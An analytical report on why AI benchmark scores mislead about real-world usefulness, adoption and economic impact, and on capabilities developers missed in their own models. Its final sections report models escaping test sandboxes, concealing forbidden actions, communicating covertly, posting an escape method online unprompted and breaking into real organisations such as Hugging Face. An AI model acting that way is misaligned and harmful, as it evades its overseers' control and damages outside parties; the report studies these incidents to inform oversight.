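A model can answer correctly on its own without being much help to the person using it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to read descriptions of medical problems and say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

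The models scored about 60 percentage points higher by themselves than members of the public did when using them. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't act on correct suggestions. The models were weaker at recommending the right kind of care, which they did 56.3% of the time by themselves. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated patients did better than the real users, so a company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients could have missed much of the problem.

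Laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports the trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked people to forecast. Few novices completed all three core tasks, with or without language models, but the group with models did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference could be due to chance.

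Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chances, but it can't rule out a doubling.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, report in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Because donating is an action rather than a reported opinion, this is stronger evidence of practical ability than a high mark for a written argument.

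The persuasion trials may have turned out differently because the AI did the whole job itself. In the medical and laboratory trials, the model's knowledge was useful only if a member of the public asked the right questions, understood the answers and acted on them. A persuasive chatbot only has to hold a conversation, which language models do well. With so few trials, this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, harms that a model can cause through text alone may appear in practice sooner than harms that require a person with practical skills.

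### Why a good score can mislead

Benchmark problems can leak into training data, so a model may reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

The audit also found errors that made models look worse than they were. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected everything a perfect programmer wrote, the programmer would score only about 84%, which is below the AI Digest survey's median forecast of 88%. Faulty tests may therefore explain some of the downward surprise on this benchmark.

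Even a sound test may check only whether a program works, and working code can still be hard to read or break a project's conventions. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept into an open-source project, to review AI-written code that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some good human work. But METR didn't let the agents respond to the reviewers' comments, as human contributors can, so many of the rejected changes might have needed only another round of work.

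Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other differences that METR had pointed out, including that few of its tasks require an agent to use a limited resource efficiently and few penalize mistakes. He argues that METR should have led with its results on the messier half of its tasks, because no model in its original study had a success rate above 30% on them. Those models are now well out of date, however, and METR found that scores on the messier tasks were rising at a similar rate to scores on the others.

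Finding the relevant information is often a large part of a job, but most benchmarks supply it in the prompt. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. In one task, the model must find the facts about a company takeover in about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work across all fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Some models also scored lower in biology and cybersecurity because their safety filters blocked the work, so a low score in those fields may reflect the developer's restrictions more than the model's ability.

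On 20 November METR published its own attempt to include harder and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still improving exponentially at some kinds of work but remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but training one to choose a research direction is much harder because the right answer may not be clear for months.

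### Minutes at work and hours on the benchmark

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their employees' own tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

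Naam compared these lengths with the time horizons implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, the time horizon at an 80% success rate doubled with about every five points on the index. Extending that relationship to newer models gives horizons of roughly six hours, 41 times as long as Google's internal figure, and nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

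Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon METR had reported by May was just over three hours, about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although it was for an Anthropic model. Measurements at this level are also very uncertain. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, at a 50% success rate, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

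A larger part of the gap may come from how each side measures the length of a task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise for METR's benchmark. But a person who knows a particular field or codebase well can be much faster than someone who is only generally skilled. Naam accepts that this could explain up to a tenfold difference. If it explained the full tenfold, the remaining gaps would be about fourfold for Google and threefold for OpenAI. At METR's usual pace of one doubling every four months, agents would close those gaps in seven or eight months.

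The task lengths in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its first report on the subject, are estimates of how long a person would have taken, not measured times. An AI agent classified each session as a success or failure, and OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. More than half the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published new figures on 18 November, this time for tasks that agents completed on their own. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update, their success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures make it possible to check roughly whether Naam's conclusion depends on his choice of an 80% success rate. Suppose the chance of success *P* falls with the length of the task *t* according to

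ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

where *a* reflects the agents' general ability and *b* how quickly they get worse as tasks get longer. Placing each success rate at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

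At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend. At 80%, it barely grew. The agents became much better at long tasks but apparently still failed about one in five tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Naam is right that progress was slow at the success rate he chose, but someone using the 50% rate could reasonably conclude from the same data that the benchmark trend had nearly held up.

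The 80% estimates are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those it is based on, so their match with Naam's adjusted figure of 16 minutes may be a coincidence. A flat curve would make sense if many failures had little to do with task length, since a vague request or a broken tool can ruin a ten-minute task as easily as a four-hour one.

Success rates also varied widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

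Because employees choose what to delegate, the overall success rate can change even if the agents don't. Suppose employees delegate only two kinds of task, monitoring and writing code to run models, with the success rates above. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate will rise from about 36% to about 47%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that some of the improvement could be due to such changes in the mix of tasks.

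Delegation can also hide progress, because staff who come to trust their agents may give them vaguer or harder work, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were delegating more high-level work and longer tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Without a fixed set of internal tasks to repeat each month, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

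Google's figures cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed, and it redacted key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam's comparison is good evidence that a time horizon of several hours on a benchmark does not mean an agent can reliably do several hours of an expert's work, but much weaker evidence that the true gap is 33 or 41 times, or that it will keep growing.

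### How quickly trial results go out of date

The developer who described his part in METR's first trial warned that anyone still citing it three months later would be making a mistake. The trial ended in June 2025. If time horizons have doubled every four months since then, they have grown roughly 19-fold. METR's second trial suggests that AI had begun to save the original developers time within about a year, but selection problems make the size of that change uncertain.

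Trials will probably always lag behind the newest models, since it takes months to recruit people, run the experiment and analyse the results. The medical trial used models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so its figure of 34.5% shouldn't be used to predict how well patients will do with a chatbot in late 2026. But it would still be a mistake to assume that patients will do well because the chatbot passes medical exams.

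Some causes of poor transfer may remain after these figures are out of date. People will still leave out symptoms when they describe an illness, and a better model will help only if it asks about them. METR found models weaker on messy tasks in early 2025 and weaker on tasks that need judgement in November 2026, though the later models were far more capable. So the gap between test scores and real work can persist even as performance on both improves.

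A failed trial also shows only what its participants got out of a model. Bean and colleagues' participants did badly with models that could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time. A doctor might have got much more out of the same models by describing the symptoms properly, and so might a patient who pasted in the full description.

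## Surprises about adoption and economic impact

People who could get good results from an AI system may never use it, and a company whose staff use one every day may not make more money. Commentary often confuses four questions: what a system can do, whether people use it, whether companies gain financially, and whether national statistics such as economic growth change. Disappointing results on any of the last three can be mistaken for evidence that the system is less capable than expected.

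### The report on company pilots

In July 2025 MIT NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, published *The GenAI Divide*, which makes the widely quoted claim that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Headlines such as Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) could easily lead readers to conclude that the AI didn't work.

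The finding, as quoted in Virtualization Review, was that 5% of pilots were "extracting millions in value", while the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss. By that measure, a pilot that saved every employee an hour a week would count as a failure if nobody could trace the saving in the company's accounts. The report's own summary had already described "no measurable" effect as "zero return" before journalists called it failure.

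According to PPC Land, the researchers examined over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these is a random sample of companies. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations, it would be about three organisations, and even with random sampling the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. Even 16% is low, so the definition of success matters more than the sample size.

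The same researchers found signs that workers considered the models useful. Fortune (2025) reports that employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, although only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. According to the Law Gazette, one corporate lawyer preferred a $20-a-month chatbot to the $50,000 contract analysis tool her organisation had installed, so an expensive pilot can fail even in an office where a cheap general-purpose model is useful.

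The report is still reasonable evidence of a weakness in the products of 2025. Its researchers blamed a "learning gap", meaning that most of the systems could not retain feedback or adapt to their context. Think Digital's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) summarises this as a problem of learning and integration rather than model quality, but remembering a user's corrections is also a capability. The report doesn't show, however, that models failed at 95% of what companies asked of them.

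### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the answers. The share answering yes was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 25.0% at the start of November 2026.

These figures give a tiny firm the same weight as a huge one, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Individuals may also use AI without their employers counting it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in a separate survey used generative AI for work in November 2025.

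The Census series is easy to misread because the Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows the share among the largest firms rising from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, but much of that jump probably came from the new wording. Shortly before the first change, the investment firm Apollo published a chart suggesting that adoption among large companies was falling. By October 2026, the largest firms' share had reached about 40% on the broader question. The second change, which followed a presidential order, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and has had little visible effect so far.

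Other samples give much higher figures. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share at 46.6%, using data on what businesses buy. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of small firms that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of the firms surveyed, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into core operations. Adoption can look surprisingly high or low depending on the survey.

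Firms' own expectations are a better baseline. The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, and *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares their answers with actual adoption. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to their expectations. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

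### Profit, jobs and finished software

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of all respondents who said AI had contributed anything to operating profit stayed at 37%. That share is far above MIT's 5%, mainly because McKinsey counted contributions of any size.

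Profits from AI could have risen even though the share was flat, since organisations that already benefited could have gained more. But the share that attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant also stayed at about 6%, which makes a large hidden increase less likely. AI could still be saving a lot of work without raising profits if competing firms all save the same amount and cut their prices. Eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, although METR's first trial showed that experienced programmers can be badly wrong about this.

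The survey also found a clear downward surprise about jobs. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, and Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39%. In Fortune (2026), Peter Cappelli of the Wharton business school recalls predictions that truck drivers would be obsolete by 2019 and argues that by 2025 it was hard to find examples of language models taking over many jobs.

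Programming gives the best view of where the gains get lost. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before the tools were so widespread. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, had these estimated effects:

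| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Saved sets of code changes (commits) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, *X*, with human effort, *H*, such as reviewing code. In a simple version with equal weights, the stage's output is

*Y* = [½*X*^*ρ* + ½*H*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

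The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The estimate is 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because someone still has to review and release the software.

The agents in this study wrote a great deal of code, so the small rise in releases is mainly a surprise about how much that code was worth. It is also partly a surprise about capability, because a more capable agent would write code that needed less review. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and it leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not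 have found them yet.

### Slow diffusion and the missing disruption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gaps like these. In slides on their essay of the same name, Narayanan separates inventions, such as language models, from the products people build with them, such as AI code editors, and both from diffusion, in which people first try a product and then adapt to it. He argues that testing a model doesn't show whether products based on it are useful. According to a summary of the essay on Basis Point Insight, diffusion is especially slow where safety is at stake, and many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools.

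The commentator Richard Hanania found the same gap more puzzling in November 2026. He argued that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI had clearly been right, which made it harder to explain why growth, job losses and radical changes in daily life had not followed. His claim about the predictions is too broad, since forecasts of rapid progress on self-driving cars and office agents were often wrong. Whether the lack of disruption is puzzling depends on when people expected it. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects AI to outperform the best experts in almost every field around the end of 2027 and eventually to make nearly everyone unemployable. But Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) reports that he expects mass unemployment much later, because companies need time to deploy AI and build robots. Low unemployment in 2026 is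 consistent with that forecast.

Some growth forecasts were bolder. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article, contrasts US growth of about 2% with Dario Amodei's prediction of 10–15% and Elon Musk's of more than 4% in 2027. No one can check Musk's forecast until that year's figures are published, and Amodei's, as the article quotes it, has no date. The article calls such hopes an illusion because even doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise total output by only 20%. Spread over ten years, however, that increase would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the current rate.

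Executives expect far less. *Firm Data on AI* reports a survey in four countries in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. A gain of less than half a percentage point a year would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in national statistics.

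One reply to Hanania is that revenue has exceeded even optimistic forecasts, including those in the AI Digest survey. But the survey used annualised revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, which overstates what a fast-growing company earned over the year. If the combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew at a constant percentage rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, they took in only about $15 billion that year. Outsiders have also had to rely largely on figures from the companies and the press. Their information should improve now that Anthropic has published the prospectus for its stock market listing, which The National's *Bubble or not, here are five predictions* (2026) describes.

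Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but they may not have profited from it yet. At $30.4 billion a year, it is also only about 0.1% of US output, so the revenue forecasts could be far too low without economic growth changing much. Lin's view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor both allow for little disruption in 2026, so the lack of disruption so far doesn't help much in choosing between them. They differ over what happens once AI can do most jobs.

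### Why slow adoption offers little protection

If only ability matters, the 95% figure, the flat profits, the missing job cuts and the ordinary growth rate no longer count as downward surprises, except where they reflect a weakness in the systems. The Metaculus questions on economic indicators and numbers of papers no longer count either. Some upward surprises also drop out, including the AI companies' revenue and ChatGPT's popularity. The self-driving cars that still needed a driver and the office agents that failed most of their projects still count as downward surprises, because those systems couldn't do the work.

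The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly affect organisations that need reliable products and have to satisfy customers and regulators. Criminals can often ignore these requirements. Suppose a model has 100 million users, and one in a million would use it to attack a hospital's computers. That is 100 attackers, and if adoption were half as fast there would still be 50. There might be more than 50, since people with a strong motive may be among the first users. Slow adoption can even increase the danger if hospitals take two years to install AI tools that find security flaws while attackers start using similar tools immediately.

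Thompson summarises the case for AI as a normal technology. On this view, a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up is normal, as it was in meatpacking and coal mining, and contests between attack and defence eventually settle into a new balance. Even if both claims are right, a few users could do serious harm in the meantime. Slow diffusion gives more protection against harms that require a laboratory, rare materials or many accomplices, because access to a model doesn't supply those.

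A developer can use its own models without waiting for customers to adopt them. In May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, while about 20% of US firms were using AI for any purpose. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo, which has had to test each stage of its cars' development on real roads, with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. AI research is less self-contained than chess, and METR found that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's staff rather than working alone. But a model can be in heavy use at the company that made it, with any dangerous abilities it has, before outside firms can adopt it.

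## What developers did not know about their own systems

Developers decide who may use a model and when, so unknowing deployment depends on what they get wrong about their own systems. A company can miss a capability entirely, underestimate its strength, or judge its strength correctly and still be surprised by where or how the model uses it. If a model breaks into a computer that its developer thought it couldn't reach, the developer may have been right about the model's hacking skills but wrong about the company's network, a mistake that better tests of ability would not have prevented.

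### Abilities that researchers found after training

The best-known example of a capability that developers did not know their models had comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google changed how they prompted models they had already trained. Researchers usually showed a model a few sample questions with answers before asking a new one. Wei and colleagues also wrote out the reasoning in each sample, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning before answering. This helps because a language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, which leaves little room for a calculation with several steps if it has to answer at once. Writing the steps down lets it use each result in the next.

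PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, solved about 18% of a set of school maths problems with standard prompts and 57% with chain-of-thought prompts, which include examples worked out step by step. The technique did little for small models, so a developer who tried it first on one could reasonably have dismissed it.

Elicitation means using prompting, tools and further training to bring out what a model can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training computation would have given the same improvement as each of several such techniques. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. If training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate used earlier for Bio Anchors, a fivefold gain is worth about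 15 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 28. Testing a model without a fivefold technique therefore gives roughly the result expected from a model trained a year earlier. However, the estimates depend on the choice of benchmarks, and the gains from several techniques don't simply multiply. Developers also now train models to reason step by step, so they no longer overlook that gain.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a more recent measurement, from a task in which a model rewrites a low-level program to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours, so changing the scaffold alone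 moved the model from just under the eight-hour mark to well past the 40-hour mark. With the experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 also beat its successor, Mythos Preview, which achieved 399-fold with the standard one. These are best results on a single task, and luck probably affects them a lot, since the older Opus 4.5 achieved 252-fold with the standard scaffold, more than Opus 4.6 did.

How well a model performs also depends on how much text it may process. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of cybersecurity tests so that it can compare them over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on company networks, and thinks the models would probably do better with even more.

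Mistakes in testing can hide ability too. Anthropic says that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It also reports that its software had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context, though some could handle a million, and that a grader had marked correct solutions on the Cybench hacking benchmark as wrong. Neither error seems to have changed a major conclusion.

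Even a test without errors can understate what a model can do. Anthropic asked models to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising flaws from the test. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had identified those two as the best candidates, failed to exploit them, and explored the others properly only when those two were gone.

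### What Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners for defensive work, largely because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, say the company did not explicitly train the model to do this and attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer that tested only for the skills it had deliberately trained would have missed this ability.

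Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These counts overstate Mythos Preview's versatility, because almost every success in Anthropic's formal version of the test relied on the same two flaws. The test also left out some of the browser's defences. Mythos Preview could still exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

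It is unclear how much this surprised Anthropic, which has not published any forecast of Mythos Preview's hacking ability made before the model was trained. The closest thing to a baseline is Anthropic's statement in March, describing Opus 4.6, that Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the statement was probably already out of date for the company's best model when it was published.

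Anthropic did record one expectation about a related skill, stealing simulated funds by exploiting flaws in blockchain programs. In 2025 it wrote that the amount its models could steal was doubling every 1.1 months and that this growth would eventually level off. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time has instead fallen to 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5. The prediction had no date, so the faster growth does not disprove it. The paper also reports that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public benchmark of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure the model's ability, so the company had to rely partly on having it search real software for undiscovered flaws.

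AISI had a clearer baseline, its November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI can't say by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. AISI is an outside tester, so results higher than it expected may not have surprised Anthropic. But two rival developers beat the trend at about the same time, which suggests that the result wasn't a quirk of one model.

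The result also changed after the announcement. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before. The simulated networks had no active defences, and AISI doesn't know how well the model would do against real networks that have them. Still, a developer's assessment can go out of date even if no new model is released.

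Anthropic knew about the model's hacking ability before it gave its partners access. Whether it understood the model before using it internally is less clear-cut. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. But according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour came to light only later, during monitored use.

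That isn't surprising given how rare the behaviour was. Early versions took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden, and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a review of 10,000 interactions would have had a 90% chance of finding no cases.

A model can also use an ability in unexpected ways while the developer is deliberately testing it. In one test, an early version of a model was told to escape from a restricted computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, and the researcher learned of the escape by email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

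### Advance warning about Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, the highest in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of new evaluations. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

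By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit-writing, though the model may have seen some of the security flaws used in the benchmark during training. OpenAI therefore also tested it on 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about, which is better evidence of its ability because it can't have memorised them. In another assessment it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser.

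OpenAI released Astra two days later with restrictions on its hacking abilities, and stated the Critical rating prominently in its *Safety overview* (2026). The public therefore had advance warning of at least this capability. OpenAI may have rated the model too highly, but the announcement also had a drawback for the company, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

The warning came later for internal use. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. The company recognised the problem within days of the evaluations, but some of that work had already exposed its staff and systems to the model with weaker protection than it thought necessary once it saw the new results.

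### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a test of their ability to write exploits. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had been treating its models as High in cybersecurity since February, so it knew they had considerable hacking skill. It was surprised mainly that the agents used that skill against a real company.

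OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their supposedly isolated test environment in late May. According to OpenAI, agents also found an unexpected way to communicate with one another that month, and in early July they caused an outage in the software they had used to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that a security alert on 27 June led staff to some of this activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop.

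The company did not know about another flaw in the same software, and the agents then used it to get out. It also seems not to have expected the agents to attack an outside organisation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed the model's behaviour as much as its own security. The Next Web adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

Published results gave a milder hint. On ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, a model has to break into a target by using a particular flaw. Cheng and colleagues reported in May that Mythos Preview broke in 226 times but used the intended flaw only 157 times, apparently finding a different way in the other 69 times. Finding another way into the assigned target is very different from attacking another company, but it shows that a model can pursue a test's goal in ways the test's designers had not planned.

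OpenAI later built a simulation to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Someone could probably have measured a tendency that common before July if they had thought to look for it.

The warnings may seem clearer now than they did then, because readers of OpenAI's account know which alerts turned out to matter. It would help to know how many similar alerts had been harmless. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7–13 July. The evidence of what OpenAI knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from its own account. But OpenAI has admitted that early signs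 could have prompted a faster response, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

ITPro also reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic already knew its models were capable of such break-ins, since it had announced Mythos Preview's abilities in April. But it was wrong about what the test environments were connected to, and apparently took months to find out.

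### Models that disappointed their makers

Developers have also overestimated their own unreleased models. In November 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes, partly because it struggled with unfamiliar coding questions. Google had similar trouble with a new version of Gemini. Anthropic had found that its unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus outperformed the older Opus, but by less than one would expect from its size and cost. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 three months later.

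The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) described a similar disappointment at Meta, which had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Some staff doubted that it was worth releasing. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and outsiders don't know exactly what the companies had hoped for. They are still better evidence of a downward surprise than a disappointing launch is, because they concern what the developers expected rather than what they promised in their marketing.

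A delay alone is weak evidence of whether a model exceeded or fell short of expectations. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and OpenAI delayed Astra, because the models were very capable. Counting every delayed model as a disappointment would misclassify both.

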